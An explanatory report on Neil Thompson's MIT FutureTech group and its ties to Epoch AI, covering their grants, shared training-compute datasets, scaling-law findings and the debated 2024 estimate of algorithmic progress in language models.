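# Neil Thompson's influence on compute-based AI forecasting and his work with Epoch AI

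## Neil Thompson's MIT group, Epoch AI and their funding

Neil Thompson directs MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing. Epoch AI, which started in 2022 as Epoch, is a research organisation that collects data on AI trends and forecasts AI development. Until about 2024 the two groups shared researchers and a funder, and wrote papers together. Their joint work belongs to compute-based forecasting, which means predicting AI progress from trends in the computing power used to train models and in how efficiently developers use it.

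### How a compute-based forecast works

Developers train an AI model by running huge numbers of simple calculations over data. Each calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) estimate that training compute has doubled every six months on average since the early 2010s. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, implies a doubling every two years.

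Hardware is only half of the story, because methods improve too. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Forecasters usually express its speed as a halving time. With a halving time of one year, a result that costs 8 units of compute today costs 4 units next year and 2 the year after. For a developer with a fixed budget, that is as good as owning twice as many chips each year. Effective compute combines the two trends in a single number:

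effective compute = physical training compute × 2^(t/h)

Here t is the number of years since some reference year and h is the halving time, also in years.

Suppose the largest model of the reference year takes 10^25 FLOP to train. Two years later, at one doubling every six months, the largest model takes 16 times as much. If the halving time is one year, better algorithms multiply that by a further 4, so effective compute has grown 64-fold. To get from there to a prediction about what the model can do, the forecaster needs a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or its training compute. Say the law has error falling by 10 percent with every tenfold increase in effective compute. A 64-fold increase then cuts the error by about 17 percent. (The halving time and the 10 percent are round numbers for illustration.)

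If the halving time is six months and everything else stays the same, effective compute grows 256-fold in the same two years, and it passes the 64-fold mark after 18 months instead of 24. The result therefore depends heavily on the halving time, which can't be looked up on a chip maker's price list. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help small and large models by the same factor, which Thompson's group later tested. It also requires both trends to continue. Growth in physical compute depends on chips and money, and Thompson's involvement began with concern about whether that growth could last.

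### Thompson and MIT FutureTech

Thompson came to AI through computer hardware. For decades manufacturers fitted more and more transistors on a chip, but they are now running into physical and economic limits on shrinking them further. According to *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), Thompson's work on what follows the end of Moore's law inspired the FutureTech project. That work linked growing computer power to advances in fields including machine learning, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

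His training also spans engineering and economics. He has a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in computer science and statistics from Berkeley, and a master's in economics from the London School of Economics. He was an assistant professor of innovation and strategy at MIT's Sloan School of Management. *Neil Thompson*, a biography from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, lists his current positions as principal research scientist at both CSAIL and the Initiative, and director of FutureTech. FutureTech now has more than 110 researchers, making it one of the largest groups at MIT.

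Accounts differ on when the group started. MIT IDE says Thompson founded it in 2019, while MIT CSAIL said he used a $13 million grant to launch it, and the funder dates that grant to March 2022. Most likely, a small lab existed first and the grant turned it into a large, named project. The funder wrote that Thompson would hire staff and "expand his lab work", which fits this explanation.

### The ties with Epoch

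Tamay Besiroglu did the most to connect the two groups. According to Epoch AI's launch announcement, Besiroglu was a researcher in Thompson's lab before becoming Epoch's associate director. Besiroglu's interests, the economics of computing and large-scale trends in machine learning, were close to Thompson's. The announcement listed a founding team of seven under the director, Jaime Sevilla, and described two lines of work: gathering and explaining data on trends in machine learning, and building quantitative models of when advanced AI will arrive. It also listed two advisers, Thompson and Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that was by then funding Thompson's lab.

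Epoch published the announcement in several places, and the copies differ on its relationship with MIT. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Epoch listed MIT's CSAIL among its close collaborators. Epoch corrected this on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it removed MIT from the list and explained in a footnote that it worked with individual researchers there but did not have permission to use the university's name to suggest a partnership.

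Those people were soon working together. In July 2022, three months after Epoch's founding, FutureTech hosted a workshop at CSAIL on the "compute divide", the gap between the computing power that companies can buy and what universities can afford. Besiroglu and colleagues thanked the workshop's participants in their January 2024 paper on the same subject. Four of the paper's six authors listed FutureTech as an affiliation and two listed Epoch, with Besiroglu listing both. *Sage Bergerson*, the grantmaker ARM Fund's record of a $2,500 stipend from March 2023 for one of the six, describes the paper as a collaboration with Epoch, FutureTech and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

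FutureTech then held a larger meeting at the MIT Museum on 12 and 13 October 2023, where more than 70 computer scientists, engineers and economists discussed AI scaling, the practice of improving models by making them bigger. They heard 15 talks. The speakers included Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Drexler of Oxford and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. Steinhardt closed with predictions for 2030, including that models would automate most mathematics research.

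In an interview afterwards, MIT IDE's *What's Next?* (2023), Thompson and Besiroglu drew somewhat different lessons from the two days. Thompson stressed that past progress had come from using disproportionately more computation for each new model, and that demand for computation was now growing faster than supply. If this continued, he said, training larger models would become prohibitively expensive and progress would slow. Data might also run short, but later. Besiroglu was more cautious, saying that the speed of scaling was uncertain and depended on model design and on trends in hardware, algorithms and data, all of which needed more research. Besiroglu also warned that AI could do serious social harm if developers scaled it too quickly and carelessly.

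Three years later, costs have risen sharply, as Thompson warned, but developers have found the money and the slowdown he also warned of has not arrived. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. It had spent $433 million in all of 2023. A compute-based forecast that treated rising costs as a hard ceiling in 2023 would have been too pessimistic.

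### After Besiroglu's departure

In April 2025 Besiroglu left Epoch to lead Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and two other Epoch employees, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, joined him. The Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) describes the angry reception. Besiroglu's departure removed the main personal link between Epoch and Thompson's lab.

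Joint papers seem to have ended a little earlier. The last prominent ones, the compute-divide paper and an estimate of the halving time for language models, date from 2024. None of the eight papers from March to June 2026 that MIT IDE features on Thompson's page has an Epoch author. The page shows only a selection, so a joint paper could exist elsewhere. But the agenda for MIT FutureTech's October 2025 conference, *How Fast will AI Automation Happen?*, also lists no speakers from Epoch, though it includes speakers from Meta, IBM, Sakana AI and many universities. MIT FutureTech still keeps a team page for Besiroglu and lists the joint papers among its publications, which looks more like an archive than a current partnership.

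The two groups have continued to work on the old questions separately. Epoch still publishes on compute and chips. FutureTech's 2026 papers include a study of progress in Nvidia's data-centre chips and another, covering 809 models, of whether leading developers have a "secret sauce" beyond computing power. The MIT group has also expanded well beyond forecasting. Its *Opportunities at FutureTech* advertises posts on robotics, how firms adopt AI, AI in science and cataloguing AI risks.

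### The grants

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that directs money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has paid for most of this work. In November 2020, it made its first grant to MIT for Thompson's research, giving $550,688 to study what better algorithms do for economic growth, collect figures on how well machine learning methods perform and how much compute they use, and model what deep learning projects cost. FutureTech and Epoch later did work together that was close to the first two tasks.

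In March 2022 Open Philanthropy followed with a grant 24 times as large, $13,277,348 over four years, so that Thompson could hire staff and expand the lab. In July 2023 it added $2,911,324, also over four years, and in 2025 it made a gift of $3,600,000. The four awards total about $20.3 million. Open Philanthropy gave the same general purpose for each, "modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing", and filed them all under potential risks from advanced AI. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and no grant to Thompson's lab under the new name is publicly known.

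The other backers MIT FutureTech has named are the National Science Foundation, Microsoft, Accenture, IBM, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and an AI programme that MIT runs with the US Air Force. The list does not include the Sloan Foundation, which is easily confused with the Sloan School, where Thompson has a post. None of these backers can have given nearly as much as Open Philanthropy. Thompson's biography says the group has received over $25 million since 2019, and if that figure covers the same years as the Open Philanthropy total, Open Philanthropy supplied up to four fifths of it. MIT FutureTech has told job applicants that it is one of Open Philanthropy's ten largest grantees in catastrophic risk and AI governance.

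Open Philanthropy also funded Epoch, but on a smaller scale. Longterm Wiki (2026), a database of grants and organisations, lists $42,000 from Open Philanthropy in April 2022 to scale up Sevilla's research group on machine learning trends. The first substantial sum was $1.96 million, also from Open Philanthropy, which supported a staff of 13 by the time of Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*. Thompson's lab received a single grant nearly seven times as large in 2022.

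Epoch and FutureTech shared a funder, an employee of that funder advised one of them, and Besiroglu worked for both. When the two groups agree on a number from before 2025, that is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be, though none of this is evidence that the money shaped the results.

### Was the money well spent?

Before the 2025 gift, when the grants totaled $16.7 million, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why Open Philanthropy thought Thompson's research was a good use of its money. The forum serves a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, and many of its members consider AI catastrophe among the most important problems. The resulting thread, *Thoughts on this $16.7M AI safety grant*, is the fullest public debate about the grants.

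The critic cited two of Thompson's papers, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* from 2020 and a 2024 model of the cost of computer vision systems, and judged the second irrelevant to existential risk. The critic also compared Thompson's group with Epoch, which had by then received much less from the same funder, $9.1 million, and whose work the critic considered "world-class" and widely read. One commenter thought the 2020 grant was defensible as a long shot but the two later ones were not. Another noted that Thompson had fewer than 2,000 citations and doubted that a programme of literature reviews and conceptual papers could need $17 million.

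Peter Slattery, who disclosed an affiliation with FutureTech, replied that the grants were for modelling trends in AI and computing, and that calling them AI safety grants was misleading. Slattery added that the money would arrive over several years, so much of the work was still to come, and that Open Philanthropy had funded neither of the two papers the critic had attacked. Slattery also pointed to the lab's influence on policy, including a citation in the 2024 *Economic Report of the President*. The critic conceded that older papers were a poor way to judge new grants but maintained that the AI safety label was accurate. The critic had the stronger argument about the label, since Open Philanthropy itself had listed all the grants under risks from advanced AI.

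A second defender argued that Thompson met the critic's standard. This commenter wrote that some of Thompson's work, often done with people from Epoch, was "pretty awesome from an x-risk perspective", and gave three examples: *Algorithmic progress in language models*, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* and *The growing influence of industry in AI research*. The critic replied that the first was really an Epoch paper, on which Thompson appeared as a "guest author". Others answered that Epoch's blog uses that phrase for anyone not on its staff, and that it doesn't indicate who did the work.

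The most detailed praise was for the line of research that the critic had dismissed. A related FutureTech paper on computer vision compares the estimated cost of automating a task with workers' wages to determine when automation would be cheaper for a firm. Earlier studies had mostly surveyed people about which jobs they thought AI could do. The commenter ranked the paper among the ten best on the economics of AI in recent years, but was surprised by the size of the grants. The commenter also expected economists and policymakers to learn more from the paper than expert AI forecasters would.

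Open Philanthropy was paying for a large staff, not the few scholars writing papers whom sceptics of the price had pictured. The 2022 grant works out at $3.3 million a year. FutureTech has advertised a postdoctoral post at $65,000 to $75,000, so the grant would cover some 45 to 50 such salaries before benefits and university overheads. That makes the sum understandable, but it doesn't settle whether a lab of that size was the best use of the money. The comparison with Epoch remains the critic's best point, but it is hard to judge because the paper that the second defender listed first was the work of both groups.

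## Datasets on training compute that the two groups shared

Researchers who forecast AI from training compute need to know how much compute past models used, but most papers don't report it. Thompson's group and the future founders of Epoch each built a dataset to supply the missing figures, and each then drew on the other's work.

The exchange began with *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), which the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum later cited against Thompson. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues searched 1,058 papers on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, for each model's score on a standard test and the amount of computation it took. The tests covered image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and picking out names in text.

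They used two measures of compute because papers disclosed different details. One was the number of FLOP needed to run data through the network once. The other, which they called hardware burden, multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time. More papers gave the details needed to calculate hardware burden, but it is less precise because some teams use their chips more efficiently than others.

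### What better performance cost

The best data came from ImageNet, a test in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Thompson and colleagues treated performance as the inverse of the error rate and found that compute rose with about its ninth power:

compute ∝ (1 / error)^9

Halving the error doubles performance, so it takes 2^9 = 512 times the compute. InfoQ's *MIT Researchers Investigate Deep Learning's Computational Burden* (2021) gives the figure as about 500. Halving the error again takes another 500-fold increase. The 95 percent interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9, so one halving could take anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times the compute. Differences in compute explained 43 percent of the variance in performance.

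Part of this demand for compute follows from how deep learning works. Neural networks benefit from having more adjustable parameters than training examples, so a developer who adds data must also enlarge the network. Training compute grows with the product of the two, which means that doubling the data quadruples the compute. In statistical theory, error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data and 16 times the compute, so compute grows with at least the fourth power of the improvement. Real models needed far more compute than that, which Thompson and colleagues took as a sign that better algorithms could save a great deal of it.

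They showed how much more data flexible models need by simulating a problem in which only 10 of 1,000 possible variables mattered. A model that started with the right 10 needed 15 observations to reach a given accuracy. A model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500, or 175 with a technique that penalises unnecessary variables. Deep learning resembles the penalised model. It can discover patterns that no expert specified, but it still has to compute with all the variables.

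Results for the other tests were much rougher. When calculated from hardware burden, the exponent was 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for object detection, name recognition and translation. With an exponent of 50, halving the error would require about 10^15 times the compute. That figure is better read as evidence that extra hardware had brought little improvement on those tests than as a usable scaling law.

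Thompson and colleagues also added a time trend to the ImageNet analysis, as a simple way to account for better algorithms. It explained a further 12 percent of the variance and implied that three years of algorithmic progress were worth a tenfold increase in compute, so the compute needed for the same performance halved about every 11 months. OpenAI, using a different method, had estimated a halving time of 16 months for ImageNet.

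They cautioned that better algorithms might mostly reduce the computing power needed to reach existing levels of performance, and do less to improve the best performance. Algorithmic gains might also require more computing power. If so, a forecaster can't simply multiply the trends in algorithms and computing power, as the formula for effective compute does.

In 2022 Thompson and colleagues revised the paper with more data. They also changed the first measure to count the operations in all of training instead of a single pass.

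| | 2020 version | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| ImageNet exponent (95% interval) | 9 (7 to 13.9) | 12.5 (10.6 to 14.1) |
| Compute needed to halve the error | about 500 times | over 5,000 times |
| Variance explained by compute | 43% | 71% |
| Three years of better algorithms | 10 times the compute | 10 times the compute |

The revision kept the tenfold figure but raised the estimate of the compute needed to halve the error rate by a factor of ten. The revised ImageNet exponent is still based on only 80 models, because so few papers disclosed enough about their training compute.

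The revision also defended comparing models from the whole field. Most scaling laws come from experiments in which one team trains larger and smaller versions of its own model. Such a law can look impressive merely because the small versions perform badly. For the image model NASNet, compute appeared to grow with only the 5.3rd power of performance. That law, extended to the compute of one of the largest vision models, predicted an error of 6.85 percent, more than two points better than the best real result. Comparing the whole field avoids this problem, but newer models differ from older ones in design, data and compute all at once, and a regression can't fully separate their effects.

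### The warning and what followed

Thompson and colleagues used these relations to estimate the cost of further progress. They projected that reducing the best ImageNet error from its 2020 level of 11.5 percent to 5 percent would take about 10^28 FLOP and $100 billion, and that reaching 1 percent would cost $10^20, roughly a million times the world's annual output. These were the optimistic figures; a formula in which compute grows exponentially with performance fitted the data about as well and gave a cost of $10^19 for reaching 5 percent.

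They did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable, so developers would have to find far more efficient methods or accept slower progress.

Two years later, the revision estimated that reaching the 5 percent error target would take 10^26 FLOP and cost $1 billion, a hundredth of the earlier estimate. By then the best error rate had fallen to 9 percent, and the projections appear to use the hardware-burden exponent, which had dropped from about 14 to 10.8. The cost estimate changed too much in two years to be a good guide to where scaling will stop.

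Developers have since used more compute than was considered prohibitive in the revision. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's language model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. The run shows that a company would pay for that much compute, but it doesn't test the ImageNet projection because Grok 4 is not an image classifier. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, by Epoch AI's count. Performance has also kept rising. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities in November 2026, scoring higher than expected from an earlier trend.

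Costs rose as Thompson had warned, but developers raised the money and also achieved some of the efficiency gains called for in the 2020 paper. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

Physical limits caused at least one delay. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article published before GPT-6 was released, describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. AI companies had run short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

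More such delays are plausible. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the compute used in training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, the runs must use a rising share of the world's chips or last longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that this growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening. The 2020 warning was therefore years too early, but the constraint behind it is real.

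### From Computer Progress to Epoch's database

In December 2021 Thompson announced Computer Progress, a website that published the data behind the paper and invited other researchers to submit results. InfoQ named the team as Thompson and the paper's three other authors, and Thompson's laboratory, CSAIL, hosts the site, so this was the MIT group's project.

Sevilla and several of Epoch's other founders were then assembling a broader dataset. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) wrote that they were collaborating with Computer Progress and had included part of its data with permission. Besides this MIT data, they used data from two other projects, Akronomicon and AI Tracker, under the same arrangement. Besiroglu was the only author to list MIT as an affiliation. Computer Progress lists the paper under "Our work", beside two of Thompson's.

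A compute-based forecast needs both datasets. Thompson's dataset relates compute to scores on particular tests, which shows how much compute an improvement takes, while Sevilla's tracks compute by date across all kinds of AI and so measures how fast developers are scaling it up.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010, compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months. They also saw a separate group of very large models, beginning with the Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015. These models used 10 to 100 times more compute than others of their time, and their compute doubled about every 10 months. The group had only 16 members in the main analysis, and the researchers said they were not confident that it was distinct.

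The six-month doubling time replaced an estimate of 3.4 months, which OpenAI researchers had found in 2018 by studying 15 systems. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing more than elevenfold a year, while doubling every six months means growing fourfold. Thompson's 2020 paper had relied on the OpenAI work for its figure of about tenfold growth a year. Over five years, tenfold annual growth gives a 100,000-fold increase and fourfold growth gives about a 1,000-fold one, so a forecaster who used the older figure would have expected costs to become unbearable much sooner.

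Epoch has continued to expand the dataset, which covered more than 3,500 models by July 2026. It labels each estimate by its likely error, with "confident" entries within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Errors of that size matter when comparing two models but much less for a trend that spans many orders of magnitude. Training compute for leading language models is currently growing fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four to six, and so doubles about every five months. This rate is close to the 2022 estimate, though it covers a narrower set of models.

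### What AI could do for economic growth

The data next went back to MIT for *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) extended Thompson's dataset to 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021 and estimated their compute with Sevilla's procedure. They studied what would happen to the economy if scientists everywhere came to depend on computing power as heavily as AI researchers do.

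Their argument starts from the difference between people and machines as inputs to research. The number of scientists is limited by population growth, but a society can build more equipment whenever it has more to invest. If equipment becomes more useful in research, firms buy more of it, each scientist becomes more productive, and new ideas arrive faster. Those ideas make the economy grow, which pays for still more equipment. In the standard growth model that they used, this loop settles at a permanently higher rate:

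productivity growth = n × (β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

Here n is population growth, while β, γ and θ measure how strongly the production of new ideas responds to capital, scientists and existing knowledge, respectively. The example uses the paper's values of 0.4 for γ and 0.5 for θ, and assumes that the population grows by 1 percent a year. If β is 0.1, research firms spend 20 percent of their budgets on capital and productivity grows by 1.25 percent a year. If β is 0.21, the capital share rises to 34 percent and productivity grows by 2.1 percent a year.

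To estimate β and γ for deep learning, they compared each model's improvement over earlier ones with its compute and the skill of its research team. They measured skill with a neural network trained on the records of 49,251 machine learning publications. The results implied that a firm doing this kind of research should spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computing. Most American science and engineering spends less than 20 percent on capital. If all research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, US productivity growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4 percent a year, 1.7 to 2 times the average of 1.2 percent since 1948.

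The growth estimate depends mostly on whether the results from computer vision extend to other fields. Besiroglu and colleagues argued that similar neural networks work across many fields and that scaling laws look alike from one field to another. But many sciences lack the plentiful labelled data and clear measure of success that computer vision has. Even within computer vision, image classification alone implies growth of 1.6 to 1.8 percent, while object detection alone implies 3.1 to 3.9 percent. Since the choice between two similar tasks can double the estimate, extending it to chemistry or medicine is very uncertain. The model also describes a long-run growth rate and doesn't predict when the economy would reach it.

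The paper takes a more hopeful view of the finding that had worried Thompson in 2020, that progress depends heavily on compute. This dependence makes progress expensive, but it also means that money can buy progress. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the benefits might not last if the growth in compute proves unsustainable.

### Who can afford large models

In the paper on the compute divide, Besiroglu and colleagues used 650 models from Sevilla's dataset to study whether researchers with less money were losing influence. They defined a model as large if it was in the top quarter for compute among models of its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers produced 81 percent.

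The way Epoch selects models could exaggerate this shift, because a company can make a model notable by putting it into a popular product. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore left out models that qualified only through wide use or a prominent deployment. Other evidence also supported the shift. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone built 16 and universities working alone built one.

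Their main concern was that fewer independent experts would be able to find flaws in large models if universities could neither build such models nor examine the ones companies build. University researchers can criticise a company's system without risking their jobs, and they are more open about their own work. In a sample of 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, industry teams were about 32 percentage points less likely than academic teams to release their code.

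Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that governments provide computing power to academics, giving priority to work that companies are likely to neglect, such as making large models safer, more secure and easier to understand. They also called for public support for sharing trained models, especially those for neglected diseases and other problems with little commercial reward. For models that companies keep private, they proposed "structured access", which would let outside researchers study a system under controlled conditions without receiving a copy, and a task force to work out how independent auditors could check developers' safety claims.

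Two public computing programmes, the US National AI Research Resource and Britain's AI Research Resource, matched the first recommendation. Besiroglu and colleagues suggested that the American programme could also set common rules for structured access. Both programmes predate the paper, so they aren't examples of its influence on policy.

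## The joint 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress and who uses it

Forecasters have to estimate the halving time from past models because they can't observe it directly. Thompson's group and Epoch did this together for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

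### Earlier work on algorithms

Thompson had already studied the question for computing in general. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms. A family is a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement if its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than the old method's. For example, if an old method needs n steps for n items and a new one needs the base-2 logarithm of n, the new method is twice as fast with 4 items and four times as fast with 16.

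About half of the families had barely improved, while 14 percent had improved enormously. The share that had improved faster than computer chips rose with problem size, from 18 percent for problems with a thousand items to 30 percent for a million items and 43 percent for a billion.

This kind of step-counting doesn't work well for neural networks, so researchers compare how much compute older and newer models need to reach the same score. The result depends heavily on which score they pick. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed that the estimated compute needed for image classification halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60 percent accuracy, but every 20 days for 88 percent. They therefore fitted one statistical model to all the scores at once, which gave a halving time of nine months. Ho and colleagues applied this approach to language. Their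 preprint also compared their result with Sherry and Thompson's, but they left the comparison out of the shorter version published at NeurIPS.

### From 231 models to a halving time

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models had all the information they needed: a publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and a score on one of three standard text collections. The score was the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. They used at most three models from each paper so that papers with many similar models wouldn't dominate.

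They started with a scaling law that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, the third is the error due to limited text, and E is the error that would remain however large the model and the amount of text became. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues mostly left E out because they couldn't estimate it precisely from their data and it made little difference.

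The law has no date in it, so it predicts the same loss for a 2013 model and a 2023 model of equal size with equal training text. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues made each parameter and each word of text count for more as time passed:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Here "years" means the time since a reference year, while a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. They put these effective quantities into the scaling law in place of N and D, then searched for the constants that best matched the losses of real models. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates add up:

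halving time = ln 2 / (a + b)

The preprint's fitted constants imply that a is about 0.06 and b about 0.90. Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by their sum (0.96) gives 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many resampled versions of the data and reported a median of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The data determine only the sum of these two rates with any confidence, because in the resampled fits one goes up when the other goes down. Neither rate differs significantly from zero by itself, so their implication that nearly all the progress came from using text more efficiently is unreliable.

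The choice of formula also affects the estimate. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants and judged each by how well it predicted models they had held back from the fit. Their preferred variant explained about 91 percent of the variance. Pooling the ten best variants gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The figures changed again at publication. In the NeurIPS text, Ho and colleagues give 6.1 months for the preferred variant and 7.5 months for the pooled ones. Their abstract keeps the headline estimate of about eight months but widens the interval to between 2 and 22 months, now at the 90 percent level. The interval of 5 to 14 months that Epoch advertised comes from the preprint and makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

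### What the estimate implies

If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months, it falls about 20,000-fold in ten years. It falls about 340-fold at the slow end of the preprint's interval and about 100 million-fold at the fast end, so an uncertainty of a few months in the halving time changes the ten-year estimate by a factor of about 300,000.

Ho and colleagues similarly calculated a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023, which implies a slightly shorter halving time of 7.5 months. They called this figure a naive extrapolation. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Their data showed no compute saving as large as 10,000-fold, but they wouldn't expect it to, since early researchers didn't train language models with huge amounts of compute.

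They also tried to estimate how much of the improvement in performance came from scale and how much from algorithms. The contribution of a better algorithm depends on whether one adds it before or after making the model bigger, so they used Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages over all possible orders. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains to larger models and more training text, and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. The share due to algorithms shrank over time, from about 41 percent of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, an older design for language models, to about 7 percent of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

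The transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM and underlies today's language models, was the largest single advance they measured. Its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to bring the same benefit, was 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This equals about two years of progress at the average rate. In the NeurIPS version, the gain is 9.6. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a web summary of the paper, attributes another 8 to 16 months of progress to the Chinchilla law, because developers learned from it how to divide their compute between model size and training text.

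### Who did the work

Seven of the nine authors listed Epoch as an affiliation and three listed MIT FutureTech. The joint first authors were Anson Ho of Epoch and Besiroglu, who belonged to both groups. Thompson and Zifan Carl Guo, an MIT undergraduate, listed only MIT affiliations. Epoch hosted the code and handled correspondence. MIT CSAIL announced the paper as the work of researchers from Epoch, FutureTech and Northeastern University, where one of the Epoch authors also had a post.

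The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum who called it an Epoch paper therefore seems right, at least about who led it. An author list can't show how much Thompson shaped the design. His clearest contribution was the earlier work on measuring algorithms.

### Weaknesses in the estimate

Compute and algorithms improved together, so they are as hard to separate here as in Thompson's ImageNet study. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this and several other problems. Their method counts better training data as algorithmic progress. Newer models can also take in longer passages of text, which by a rough calculation could explain a loss reduction 10 to 60 percent as large as the one the researchers credited to algorithms. They studied only pretraining, so they left out techniques applied afterward, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

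They also warned that some innovations work better at large scale than at small scale, which their formula ignores.

In August 2025 the economist Parker Whitfill raised a more damaging objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025) pointed out that they don't, and that a developer's algorithms influence how much compute it chooses to use.

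If a company has much better methods than its rival, it can match or beat the rival's model with a smaller training run. This makes scale look less useful in the data than it is, so the fit attributes too much of the improvement over the years to algorithms. If the companies with the best methods also do the largest training runs, the fit instead understates algorithmic progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 93 percent when better methods were used with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5 percent when they were used with more data (a correlation of +0.5).

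To judge which error was more likely, Whitfill looked at β, the constant that sets how much extra text helps. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a value of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues had found 0.04. The rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate this way would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years, three times slower than Moore's law. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument and, in a forum post titled *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, described it as "weak evidence".

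Ho and colleagues had noticed the mismatch in 2024 and offered another explanation. Most of their models fell in a range of compute where scaling laws with quite different constants predict similar results, so they couldn't determine from the data which constants were right. But in February 2026, Ho called the new objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and agreed that the assumption of equal algorithms was false.

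Ho still thinks progress is fast, because estimates from different approaches all show the compute needed for the same performance falling several-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a two- to fivefold reduction a year. If the compute needed had halved every six years, it would have fallen by only about 40 percent in the five years between the two models. Whitfill and two colleagues later estimated a reduction of about threefold a year, almost the same as the 2024 figure. The full ninefold correction is therefore probably too large, but the objection is a good reason to distrust the narrow interval in the preprint.

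### Later estimates

Epoch has since tried a different method, without MIT. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), all at Epoch AI or Google DeepMind, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then measured how much extra compute raises the score within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share the same methods, so differences between their scores should reflect compute alone. This answers part of Whitfill's objection. The researchers counted any rise in leading models' scores that compute did not explain as algorithmic progress.

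They found that the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. The estimate varied by model family, from about fourfold with Llama 2 to 20-fold with Llama 3.1, and they could not explain the difference.

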